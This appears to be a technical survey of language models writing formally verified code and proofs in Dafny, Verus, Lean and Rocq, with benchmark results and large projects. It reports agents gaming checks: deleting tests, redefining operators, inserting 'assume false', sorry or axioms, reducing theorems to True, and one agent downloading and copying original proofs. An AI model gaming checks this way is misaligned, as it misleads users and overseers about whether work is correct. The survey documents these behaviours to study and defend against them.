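Passing a differential test covers only the inputs that the fuzzer tried and the results that the tool compared. A tool that compares return values will not detect that the new version writes a different file, leaks memory or takes ten times as long. Multithreaded programs are hard to compare because differences in timing can make even two runs of the same program differ. Differential testing also does not show whether the new code is safe, since a model can copy C's memory errors into Rust by marking code as `unsafe`. A separate check has to count the uses of `unsafe`.

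Comparing two existing functions has a similar weakness. Naziri and colleagues describe a test that found a bug in PostgreSQL by computing the same value with two of the database's functions. If both functions had contained the same mistake, the test would have passed.

### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Suppose a user asks for the average delay of a day's trains, and the model writes code that counts each cancelled train as a delay of 0. If the same model then writes a test with one cancelled train, the test's expected average will probably include that 0 too. The test passes with full coverage and kills every mutant, but the code does not compute the average the user wanted.

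Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, distinguish this shared misunderstanding from two other problems. The first is that an agent may work towards passing the tests instead of doing the task. They cite SpecBench, where frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden ones that combined several features. Some of the programs had memorised the test inputs. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so any pass reveals a shortcut. Some agents passed by deleting tests or redefining operators. The second problem is that an agent may write correct code but test only the cases it had in mind.

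To reduce all three, Sion and April propose a separate verifier that works in two phases. First, it receives the specification and the program's interface but not the code, and writes tests that nobody may change later. Then it reads the code and adds tests for surviving mutants and unusual inputs. If a test fails, the agent that wrote the program receives the failing input and the rule it broke, but not the test itself, so the agent cannot tailor the code to the tests.

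One experiment compared the programmer's own tests with those of an independent verifier on three services that keep data between requests, with 46 planted faults in total. A verifier that started with a fresh context caught significantly more of the faults than the programmer's tests. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, though its tests occasionally checked for the wrong result. The original programs were correct, so the experiment mainly measured incomplete testing, not shared misunderstanding.

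Using a verifier from another company did not increase the number of faults found. Different models learn from much of the same material, so they may make the same mistakes. Sion and April point to a 1980s experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which even programs written independently by different people tended to fail on the same inputs.

Tests are more independent when they draw on a source outside the model, such as a manual or an older program. In the study by Naziri and colleagues, the rule behind the test came from documentation in 78% of cases and from the code in 14%. A rule taken from the code can reveal an inconsistency between two parts of a program, but it will be wrong if the code is consistently wrong.

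## Generating code that a program verifier accepts

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus can prove that code is correct for every input, but few teams have used them because writing the annotations they need takes so much skilled work. Language models can now do much of this work. If the specification is right and the model cannot turn off the check, the verifier will reject any faulty program, whatever mistakes the model makes.

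### From code to formulas

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and programmers can compile verified Dafny code to Python, Java or C++. Verus verifies Rust code, and its users write specifications and proofs in Rust syntax. Both rely on the SMT solver Z3.

This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
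  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |xs| ==> xs[k] <= m
  ensures m in xs
{
  m := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> xs[k] <= m
    invariant m in xs
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list must not be empty. The `ensures` lines are the postconditions that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is in the list. The precondition and postconditions together form the method's contract. Without the second postcondition, a method that returned a very large number would satisfy the contract for many lists.

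Dafny cannot try every list, so it reasons about one arbitrary pass through the loop. About the variables that the loop changes, it assumes only what the invariants state. Let n be the length of the list and I(i, m) the three invariants together. Z3 has to prove three things:

1. **Start:** if n > 0, then I(1, xs[0]) is true. The only element before position 1 is xs[0], which is in the list and no larger than itself.
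2. **Preservation:** if I(i, m) is true and i < n, then I(i + 1, m′) is true, where m′ is the larger of m and xs[i]. The earlier elements are at most m, so they are at most m′, and so is xs[i].
3. **Result:** if I(i, m) is true and i ≥ n, then the postconditions hold. The first invariant says that i ≤ n, so i = n, and the second invariant now covers the whole list.

For each of these, Dafny gives Z3 the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion. If no values satisfy both, the conclusion always follows from the assumptions. Dafny must also prove that every index lies inside the list and that the loop ends, which it does because n − i shrinks with each pass. In Verus, programmers must also prove that sums fit in Rust's fixed-size integers.

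Because the loop runs while `i < |xs|`, a model might write the first invariant as `1 <= i < |xs|`. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the invariant on entry. For the list [7], `i` starts at 1, and 1 < 1 is false. With longer lists, the invariant fails after the last pass. Changing `<` to `<=` repairs both errors.

An invariant can also be true but too weak. Suppose the model replaces the second invariant with `xs[i-1] <= m`, which compares `m` only with the last element visited. This is true at the start and after every pass, but Dafny cannot prove the first postcondition. If the list is `[5, 3]`, `i` is 2 and `m` is 3, all the invariants are true and the loop stops with the wrong answer. The real program never reaches this state, but the invariants do not rule it out. Comparing `m` with every element before `i` fixes the invariant.

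### Repairing a proof with the verifier's errors

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, describe the basic loop for combining a model with a verifier:

1. The model receives the contract and writes the code and the annotations.
2. A script checks for attempts to bypass the verifier, such as the line `assume false`. Everything follows from a false assumption, so the verifier would accept any code after that line.
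3. The verifier runs on the complete file.
4. If either check fails, the model receives its file and the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

AutoVerus, a 2024 system for Verus, adds proofs to finished code in three phases. A language model first drafts several proofs, mainly loop invariants. It then refines the drafts using general advice about common omissions, such as leaving an array's length out of an invariant. Finally, AutoVerus runs Verus and chooses a repair prompt for the type of error. The system completed more than 90% of 150 small proof tasks, over half of them in less than 30 seconds or three calls to the model.

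*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop that also keeps a memory. The model proposes a whole file, and a script checks that it still contains the original contract and no forbidden constructs. Dafny then reports any conditions it could not prove, with their line numbers and sometimes with values that violate them. If Dafny accepts the file, a second model looks for subtler cheating, such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. After each round, a model updates a set of notes on the lessons from all attempts so far. The next attempt starts from these notes and the full text of the previous attempt. AxDafny allows 20 attempts.

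The VeruSAGE agent has more specialised parts. According to *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026), a planner chooses one of 35 repair actions after each error and passes it to one of 15 sub-agents, such as one that suggests facts from the Verus standard library. This design helps weak models more than strong ones. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary coding agents that could run Verus at any time. The specialised agent raised o4-mini's success rate from 17% to 41% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 81% to 67%. Its limit of 20 steps or 20 minutes may explain part of the drop.

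Advice based on earlier failures has had mixed results. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts diagnose failed proofs and write procedures for avoiding them. They gave agents either these procedures or general advice of the same length. On 31 small programs, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 19 times with the procedures and 15 times with the general advice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 16 times with the procedures and 18 times with the general advice. Neither difference was statistically significant.

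### Proposing loop invariants for a checker

Some tools, such as the Dafny project's dafny-annotator, use a model only to guess annotations for finished code. In its developers' example, a method finds the whole-number square root of N by starting with r = 0 and adding 1 to r while (r + 1)² ≤ N. When the loop stops, N < (r + 1)² must hold, but Dafny cannot prove that r² ≤ N until somebody adds it as a loop invariant. The invariant is easy to check, because the loop adds 1 to r only after testing that the new r will satisfy it.

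The model generates five annotations without specifying their positions. The tool tries each one at every permitted place, keeps the first that Dafny can prove, and repeats the process up to five times. On 83 programs that failed without annotations, the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 15.7% of the time, and 50.6% after training on other Dafny programs.

Accepting one annotation at a time fails when two invariants each need the other to be proved. An older algorithm, Houdini, avoids this by starting with all the candidates. It assumes they are all true before an iteration of the loop, deletes any that are false when the loop starts or after the iteration, and repeats with the rest until none fail. The remaining invariants are correct, whatever else the model guessed, but they may be too weak to prove the result.

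A bounded model checker, such as CBMC for C programs, can reject false guesses quickly. It examines every run of a program up to a fixed number of passes through each loop. For `Max`, a list with one element is enough to refute `i < |xs|`, and the tool can return that list to the model as a counterexample. But a guess that survives five passes may fail on the sixth, so a solver still has to prove the start, preservation and result conditions. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) mentions two benchmarks for such checks: Code2Inv, which tests invariant generation on small C-style programs, and SV-COMP, which has larger C programs with fixed safety properties.

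Ordinary testing can also expose an invariant that is true but too weak. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) ran a Python copy of each algorithm on random inputs before attempting the proof. Their tool first checks whether the invariants are true in these runs. It then alters some values in a recorded state, keeps the altered state if the invariants still hold, and runs the code from there. If the invariants fail afterwards, they are too weak to prove that each pass of the loop preserves them. The tool also removes invariants one by one to see which are necessary. They used it again on seven proof steps that every other technique had failed to prove, and all seven turned out to be false.

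### Results from 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks differ in how much they give the model. In the easiest tasks, the model receives a contract and working code and writes only the proof. In vericoding, it receives the contract and writes both the code and the proof. In the hardest tasks, it gets only a description in English.

Deng and colleagues tested the hardest version in 2025, with 154 tasks from VerifyThis, an annual competition for human experts. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.62% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.37% after four rounds of feedback. A task counted as passed if the verifier accepted the file, even though the model had written the specification itself.

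In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues released 12,504 specifications for vericoding. Existing models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding English descriptions made no significant difference. But the tasks differed between languages, so the gaps in success rate partly reflect how hard the problems were.

*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) removed this difference by having experts write matching contracts in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, balanced trees and shortest paths. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of programs that the checker accepted. The second is the share that a language model also judged to implement the requested algorithm without cheating.

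| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ten runs of 15 rounds | 44.2% / 28.6% | 13.0% / 10.4% | 26.0% / 14.3% |

Some of the rejected programs bypassed the proof. Others used a simpler algorithm that satisfied the same contract, for example by leaving out a step that only makes the program faster. Gemini's Dafny score nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B soon stopped improving and gained more from fresh attempts.

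In Dafny, models could usually write valid code and work on the logic. In Verus they often had trouble with the syntax, and in Lean they invented proof commands. Models also have few examples to learn from. A GitHub search by Breen and colleagues in June 2026 found about 120,000 Dafny files, compared with 400 million Python files. For Verus, *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) counted fewer than 500 verified files. Researchers have since generated millions of verified programs for training, including 6.9 million in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026).

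In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reported that AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 (92.7%) of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, where the model restores missing annotations to existing programs. A single attempt by the same model verified 68.5%, and most of the improvement over that came within the first five rounds. The 92.7% may not have been a record, since Bursuc and colleagues had already reported that models' success at verifying existing Dafny code had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Some DafnyBench programs may also need little help, since 243 of 326 programs from the collection still verified after dafny-annotator's developers removed all their annotations.

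AxDafny did less well on 250 programming contest problems for which it had to write both the code and the proof. It verified 56.4% overall and 28% of the hardest group, compared with 11.6% and 4% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Breen and colleagues compiled the verified programs to Python and ran the contest tests. Of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems, 32 passed, 39 were too slow and four used too much memory. Of the 52 for medium problems, only six passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer. The contracts did not limit running time, so the model could choose slow algorithms that were easier to verify, and Dafny's translation to Python slowed the programs further.

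The newest scores for writing proofs are much higher. VeriContest, a set of contest problems in Rust published in May 2026, measured each skill separately. With one attempt per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 92.18% of the time, but when given code and a contract, it wrote an accepted Verus proof only 13.95% of the time. In October, in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowed it ten rounds. It proved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt, at a median cost of $0.92. The reference proofs had been public since May, so Opus may have seen some of them in training. The researchers develop a rival tool, so they are unlikely to have exaggerated the result for Verus.

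With human guidance, models can also verify much harder algorithms. In November 2026, Wesselink and colleagues reported verified Dafny versions of 37 algorithms, mostly graph algorithms, which AlgoVeri's models had done badly on. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 wrote the code and proofs, while a person approved each contract and sometimes changed the strategy. The largest, which tests whether a graph stays connected after any two points are removed, took 9,731 lines of Dafny and 14 days. The researchers list only the algorithms they verified, so the work does not give a success rate.

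### Why small successes do not compose

A verifier checks each function separately. When another method calls `Max`, Dafny uses only the contract of `Max` and ignores its body. If the contract lacked the line `ensures m in xs`, `Max` would still verify, but when a caller used the result to look up the position of the largest element, Dafny could not prove that such a position exists. Somebody would have to strengthen the contract, prove `Max` again and recheck every method that calls it.

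Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested models on this problem with DafnyCOMP, a set of 400 programs with two to five functions each. The models had to write contracts and annotations that let the whole program verify. On the 300 programs in which the functions form a chain, the best model succeeded on 2% with eight tries at each. The same models wrote valid syntax more than 99% of the time and verified over 58% of programs in earlier single-function benchmarks.

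If each function succeeded independently 58% of the time, a pair would succeed about 34% of the time and a chain of five about 7%. The actual result was lower, although the functions may also have been harder. Xu and colleagues found contracts too fragile for other functions to use, proofs that did not match the code, and reasoning that changed from one step to the next. The models they tested are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, which may do better.

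Real systems have a similar difficulty with lemmas, which are statements that a programmer proves once and then uses in other proofs. VeruSAGE-Bench consists of 849 functions and lemmas from eight verified Rust projects, including operating systems and storage software. A task contains 498 lines of specification on average. The original human proofs needed only about one line of loop invariants per task but used 2.6 helper lemmas. In the standard tasks, the model receives the statements of these lemmas without their proofs. Yang and colleagues also removed the lemmas completely from the 460 tasks that had used them:

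| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 849, with lemma statements | 81% | 94% |
| The 460 that used lemmas, with statements | 71% | 92% |
| The same 460, without lemmas | 57% | 87% |
| The hardest project, without lemmas | 19% | 41% |

Memory of published proofs does not explain these scores. Opus proved 93% of the tasks from the operating system Atmosphere, a project that was not yet public when the models were trained. The agents also finished 33 proofs that human experts had left incomplete in an operating system. But Opus cost $13.65 per task with the lemma statements, $52 without them and $96 on the hardest project. It gave up on one task after spending more than $500.

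The hardest project, Anvil Controller, manages computing clusters. The people who wrote its proofs often proved a stronger statement than they needed, because knowing that the weaker one held before a step of the system was not enough to prove that it held afterward. `Max` has the same problem when its invariant mentions only the last element. Finding the right stronger statement is much harder when it concerns the state of a whole cluster.

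By November 2026, newer models could rebuild longer chains of lemmas. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 60 main proofs from six projects into a series of levels. The first level removes the proof of one lemma. Later levels remove more of the original proof, until the last leaves only the main function or theorem and its specification. With a limit of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol completed the last level for 52 of the 60 proofs, including every proof with fewer than 50 levels.

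All eight failures had at least 86 levels, and these long series contain most of the levels. Sol could reliably solve only 35% of the levels, meaning more than half the time. It reached about level 23 of the 894 in Anvil's longest proof. The spending limit only partly explains this, because the cheaper GPT-6 Luna also scored 35% and never reached the limit in a test on the longest proofs. On another project, the same three lemmas caused all of Luna's failures over a range of more than 100 levels.

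Sol mostly divided up the proofs in its own way, and only 11% of the deleted lemmas reappeared in its solutions. In an early trial with internet access, however, it downloaded the original project in 11 attempts and copied the proofs. Silva and colleagues discarded those results and cut off the agents' network access.

### Equivalent programs and brittle proofs

Two programs that do the same job can require very different proofs. A recursive version of `Max` that compares the first element with the maximum of the rest would need no loop invariant, because the contract already states what is true of the result for the shorter list. A version that uses a loop needs an invariant that describes the partly finished computation. The proof also depends on the data structure, since arrays require proofs that each index is in range, while linked lists often require lemmas about how the list divides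 into a first element and the rest.

In *Diversifying to Verify*, Yu and Martins (2026) used these differences to find programs that are easier to prove. For each of 73 tasks, a model wrote four versions for the verifier Why3, one for each combination of arrays or lists with loops or recursion. After two rounds of repair, Why3 verified 154 of the 292 versions, including at least one for 49 of the tasks. The best single combination succeeded on 44 tasks, so writing all four added only five. The array and list contracts were meant to express the same task, but the researchers did not prove them equivalent.

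Verification can also fail when the program and all its annotations are correct. A statement about every element of a list gives the solver unlimited cases, so it uses rules of thumb to decide which to try. Each additional invariant, definition or contract adds more cases. As a result, a small edit can turn a quick proof into a timeout, even if it does not affect the logic of the proof.

Wesselink and colleagues measured verification effort in the solver's resource units. Dafny normally checks several statements in one query. For an algorithm that finds groups of connected points in a graph, checking each statement separately reduced the effort from 113.2 million units to 5.2 million. But the same change made verification of another graph algorithm's main method run out of memory until the researchers hid some definitions from the solver. Verification of a third algorithm, Lengauer–Tarjan,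 had 36 timeouts while some definitions were still visible. Hiding all of them from the main method and moving the reasoning into small lemmas removed every timeout and cut the effort from 2,098 million units to 144 million.

A timeout gives the model little information, because the statement may be false, a fact may be missing, or the solver may have too much to process. Models also fail to identify which steps the solver can do alone. Yang and colleagues found that the proofs Sonnet 4.5 completed had a median of 24 added lines, compared with nine in the human versions. In one proof, the researchers could delete 16 lines because a lemma from the standard library was enough.

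This brittleness makes verified programs harder to maintain, though it does not make the verifier accept wrong ones. Silva and colleagues left out two of the VeruSAGE projects because they no longer verified with any version of Verus that the researchers could build. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that a Verus result also cannot be rechecked outside Verus, whereas a Lean file contains a complete proof that the kernel can recheck.

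## Proving existing software correct with proof assistants

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq take more work than a verifier such as Dafny, because a person or a model has to write out the proof instead of leaving it to a solver, but they can prove statements that solvers cannot handle. For decades, the effort limited their use to a few projects with expert teams. In autumn 2026, language models used them to prove properties of the compiled code of more than a hundred open-source libraries and of the software that encrypts Signal messages.

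### Goals, tactics and the kernel

Suppose a program adds up a long list in two batches, perhaps to compute an average. This Lean file defines a function that adds up a list and proves that the two batches give the right total:

```lean
def total : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

theorem total_append (xs ys : List Nat) :
    total (xs ++ ys) = total xs + total ys := by
  induction xs with
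  | nil => simp [total]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [List.cons_append, total, ih, Nat.add_assoc]
```

Here `x :: xs` is a list with the first element `x` and the remainder `xs`, and `++` joins two lists.

A goal is a statement that the proof still has to establish, together with the facts available for doing so. A tactic is a command that solves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The proof starts with the theorem itself as its only goal. The tactic `induction` replaces this with two:

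1. The theorem for an empty first list: `total ([] ++ ys) = total [] + total ys`.
2. The theorem for a first list with at least one element: `total (x :: xs ++ ys) = total (x :: xs) + total ys`. Here the proof may use the fact `ih`, which states that the theorem is true for the shorter list `xs`.

The first goal holds because both sides equal `total ys`. For the second, the last line of the proof turns the left side into x + (total xs + total ys) and the right side into (x + total xs) + total ys. These are equal by `Nat.add_assoc`, a lemma from Lean's library which states that the position of the brackets in a sum does not matter.

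If a model omits `Nat.add_assoc`, Lean displays the unproved equation, which makes the missing lemma easy to identify. If the model invents a lemma, Lean reports that it does not exist. Some tactics are large programs that can contain bugs, but each tactic has to produce part of a complete formal proof, which the kernel checks against the basic rules of logic. An invented step therefore wastes time and tokens but cannot make a false theorem pass.

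This argument assumes that the kernel is correct. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, mentions that Lean's kernel had a soundness bug, which can make it accept an invalid proof. Running a second, independently written checker on the same proof reduces the risk.

### The cost of proofs by hand

The best-known example of how much work it used to take to prove software correct is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or 23 lines of proof and half a working day for every line of code. Writing the kernel had taken about two person-years.

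Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concluded that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Most of the damage also falls on users rather than developers. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. In December 2025 he predicted that language models would soon make proofs so much cheaper that formal verification would become mainstream. Developers would then mainly have to make sure they were proving the right properties.

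The evidence at the time was mixed on how well language models could write proofs. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of small programming tasks in Lean, the best model in the published results completed only 4.9% of the proofs. But *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes Claude Code completing many complex proof steps on its own, with an expert acting as project manager.

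Eleven months after the prediction, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI had made formal verification mainstream. Keles points to new companies, large verification projects and interest from people who develop coding tools. These are signs of attention and investment, but they don't show what share of ordinary software has been proved correct, which is surely still tiny.

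### How an agent writes a proof

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, describe an agent that writes proofs in Rocq much as a human expert would:

1. The agent reads the theorem and the definitions it uses.
2. It searches the project for lemmas that might help and reads the promising ones.
3. It writes or revises the complete proof.
4. Rocq checks the proof. If the check fails, the agent receives the errors and returns to step 2 or 3.

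Earlier systems often gave the model a fixed selection of lemmas. If a lemma the proof needed was missing, the model had to prove it again or fail. Other systems had the model choose one tactic at a time, which works badly for long proofs because early mistakes accumulate. One such system for seL4 proved 77% of theorems on average but only about 20% of those whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

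RAIN also improves the error messages. When a tactic tries to rewrite part of a goal and finds nothing that matches, Rocq's command-line message does not include the goal. Without it, it is hard to tell whether the model picked the wrong fact, applied it in the wrong direction or made a mistake earlier. RAIN therefore temporarily inserts a command just before the failing step to display the goal and the available facts. Rocq also stops at the first error, so RAIN temporarily skips the failing branch of the proof and collects up to two errors from later branches. Similar failures in several branches may mean that the agent split the proof into the wrong cases.

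RAIN, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-v4-flash, proved 91 of 100 theorems from real Rocq projects with one attempt at each. The earlier system PALM could process 93 of these theorems and proved 61 of them in up to 40 attempts. RAIN proved 84 of the same 93.

Ordinary coding agents did about as well as RAIN. Over ten attempts per theorem, RAIN succeeded 89.8% of the time and Claude Code with the same model 85.7%. With GPT-5.4, the coding agent Codex succeeded 94.7% of the time and RAIN 92.7%. Most of the progress over older systems therefore seems to come from stronger models and the freedom to search and retry, which all these agents have. RAIN's main advantage is its lower cost. With DeepSeek, it cost about 1.4 cents per theorem, half as much as Claude Code.

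RAIN also succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on a project published after the model's release, so the model had not simply memorised the proofs. But most of these theorems are fairly simple. In the main sample, 89 of the 100 had human proofs of at most 30 steps.

### Keeping the theorem fixed

As with program verifiers, an agent that can edit the file may succeed without proving the theorem its user wanted. In a proof assistant, it has at least three ways to do so:

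- It can weaken the statement, for example by proving `total_append` only for an empty `ys`.
- It can skip a step with a command such as `sorry` in Lean or `Admitted` in Rocq. These commands exist so that people can leave gaps while they work.
- It can add an axiom, which is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If the agent declares `total_append` as an axiom, nothing remains to be done.

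RAIN guards against all three. Its checking program records the theorem before the agent starts and rejects the result if the wording has changed. It also searches the file for commands that skip proofs and compares the project's axioms with the original ones.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with a stricter procedure. The agent may write only in marked regions, and the grader copies those regions into a fresh version of the project. Only axioms on a permitted list are allowed, which excludes any that the agent has added. A set of rules and a second model then check for subtler tricks. For instance, Lean lets a programmer attach faster code to a definition without proving that the two agree, so an agent could prove a theorem about one function and run another.

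Agents do fail these checks. When GPT-5.5 ran at its highest setting on Vero, the grader rejected its answers as cheating on 14% of the specifications the model left unsolved.

### From single functions to whole projects

Vero, by several of the researchers behind VERINA, tests how much agents have improved since 2025. It has 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. In a small banking example, one specification states that creating an account that does not exist yet and then reading its balance gives zero. The types, function signatures and specifications are fixed. The agent has 90 minutes either to write the functions and prove that they meet every specification or, in a version that looks easier, to write only the proofs for finished functions.

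| Agent | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium setting | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications across all the projects but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it missed tended to depend on the same few facts about the whole project, such as a property that every operation preserves. Agents that completed a project had usually built a library of shared lemmas, which made up about 70% of their proof text. Among the other agents, the pass rate was 83.9% for specifications that needed no such lemmas and 50.6% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

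The Claude models were still writing when time ran out, so the time limit accounts for part of their low scores. All four agents settled on their code early. When they got stuck on a proof, they kept working on it and rarely rewrote the code to make it easier to prove. In the five cases where an agent chose a simpler algorithm than the original, it proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. The simpler programs were correct but slower.

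People working with agents over weeks have verified larger software. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker prevents conflicting access to the same data. The work produced 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

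*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about 22 C functions in a widely used compression library. People kept control of the function contracts, and agents wrote and repaired the proofs in 1,595 sessions over 70 days. The proof for the central decoding function is 183,268 lines long, nearly as long as the whole seL4 proof of 2009. Agents tend to write much longer proofs than experts do, so line count is a poor measure of their achievement.

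### Moving and improving a verified compiler

A proof about source code leaves open whether the compiler translates it correctly. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, closes most of this gap with a theorem that, in simplified form, reads:

compile(p) = OK(a) ⇒ every behaviour of a is one that p allows

Here p is the C program and a is the assembly code. If p performs an undefined operation, the theorem does not restrict what a does afterwards. It also does not cover the parser that reads the C text, or the assembler and linker that produce the final file.

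The first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved the current version, with 149,038 lines of Rocq in the relevant part, to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed many coding agents working in parallel. The main danger was that an early mistake in a shared definition would spread to everything built on it, so the work followed a fixed order:

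1. Agents tried out risky design choices on small examples. For instance, Rocq can store an infinite sequence of program events as data, and Lean needs another representation.
2. They divided the compiler into 166 units and translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most proofs for later.
3. Other agents compared every translated statement with the original.
4. Only then did agents write the proofs.
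5. The expert guided further sessions on the proofs that remained.

In the first round, the comparison in the third step found 1,091 theorem statements that agents had reduced to `True`. Lean accepts such statements, and anyone can prove them in one step, but the proofs establish nothing about the compiler. Freezing the statements at that point would have preserved the mistake.

The agents proved all 4,908 recorded statements with no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction, and nearly all the others were about organising the work. In tests, the Lean and Rocq versions produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs at the higher optimisation level. These tests are good evidence that the translation is faithful, but nobody has proved that it is. The agents had a complete proof to follow, so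 six weeks is not an estimate of how long it would take to verify a new compiler.

A verified compiler also lets an agent experiment with optimisations safely. If an agent adds one that changes what programs do, the theorem can no longer be proved, and the build fails. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make compiled programs faster in each version:

| Starting point | Reduction in running time, 29 small programs | Reduction in running time, ten inputs from a standard benchmark | Variants that built with complete proofs |
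|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert in Lean | 11.7% | 6.9% | 106 |
| CompCert in Rocq | 2.3% | 2.2% | 40 |

The successful changes in Lean included unrolling short loops, inlining functions and reordering instructions. Both percentages compare the result with the original Rocq compiler, so they include any differences between the two versions before the agent started. The experiment had only one run in each language, so it cannot show whether the difference came from Lean itself, the project's layout or luck, but it does show that an agent can improve a mature compiler without weakening its guarantee.

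### Proofs about source code and machine code

Most projects verify source code. Microsoft does this for new algorithms in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use, according to its paper *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*. Its developers write the algorithms in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates the code into Lean for the proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that agents' proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust. The seL4 proofs took half a day of an expert's time per line of C. The algorithms and properties differ, but the gap is far too large for those differences to explain.

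With this approach, the trusted base includes the translation into Lean and the Rust compiler. The alternative is to prove theorems about the machine code that the processor runs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives several reasons to do so:

- A proof about the finished binary also rules out errors that the compiler introduced.
- A processor's instructions have simpler rules than a language like C, so the trusted model can be smaller.
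- The same model works for programs in any language, including hand-written machine code.

The proofs become much longer because machine code has no named variables or lists, only registers and memory addresses. An invariant for `Max` would have to state which register contains the address of the next element and that this address lies inside the list. Few people would write such proofs by hand, but agents can produce them in large numbers.

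A theorem proved for one processor may not hold for another. For example, if the C version of `average` divides by 0, the division instruction returns −1 on RISC-V and 0 on AArch64 (64-bit ARM). On x86, it raises an exception that normally stops the program.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest set of such proofs so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, worked on 123 libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. Writing a specification for each library would have taken experts a long time, so they used the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses and had Claude prove that no input below a certain size makes a harness crash.

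Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how this works:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program that needs no other files. It also inserts checks that stop the program after an invalid memory access or an undefined operation. With these checks, the C version of `average` would crash on an empty list instead of continuing with −1.
2. A script combines the program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically.
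3. A Claude agent writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The script generates a new theorem for the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

For a compiled program B, the theorem is roughly:

for every input d smaller than 64 MB and every environment e, run(B, d, e) ends normally

The environment includes where the program's data lies in memory and how the operating system responds to the program's requests. The proof has to cover every possibility the models list. A program ends normally only if it finishes without memory errors or failed assertions. If a harness compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the theorem also establishes that they match.

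The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The 64 MB limit is configurable, but raising it requires generating the theorem and proving it again.

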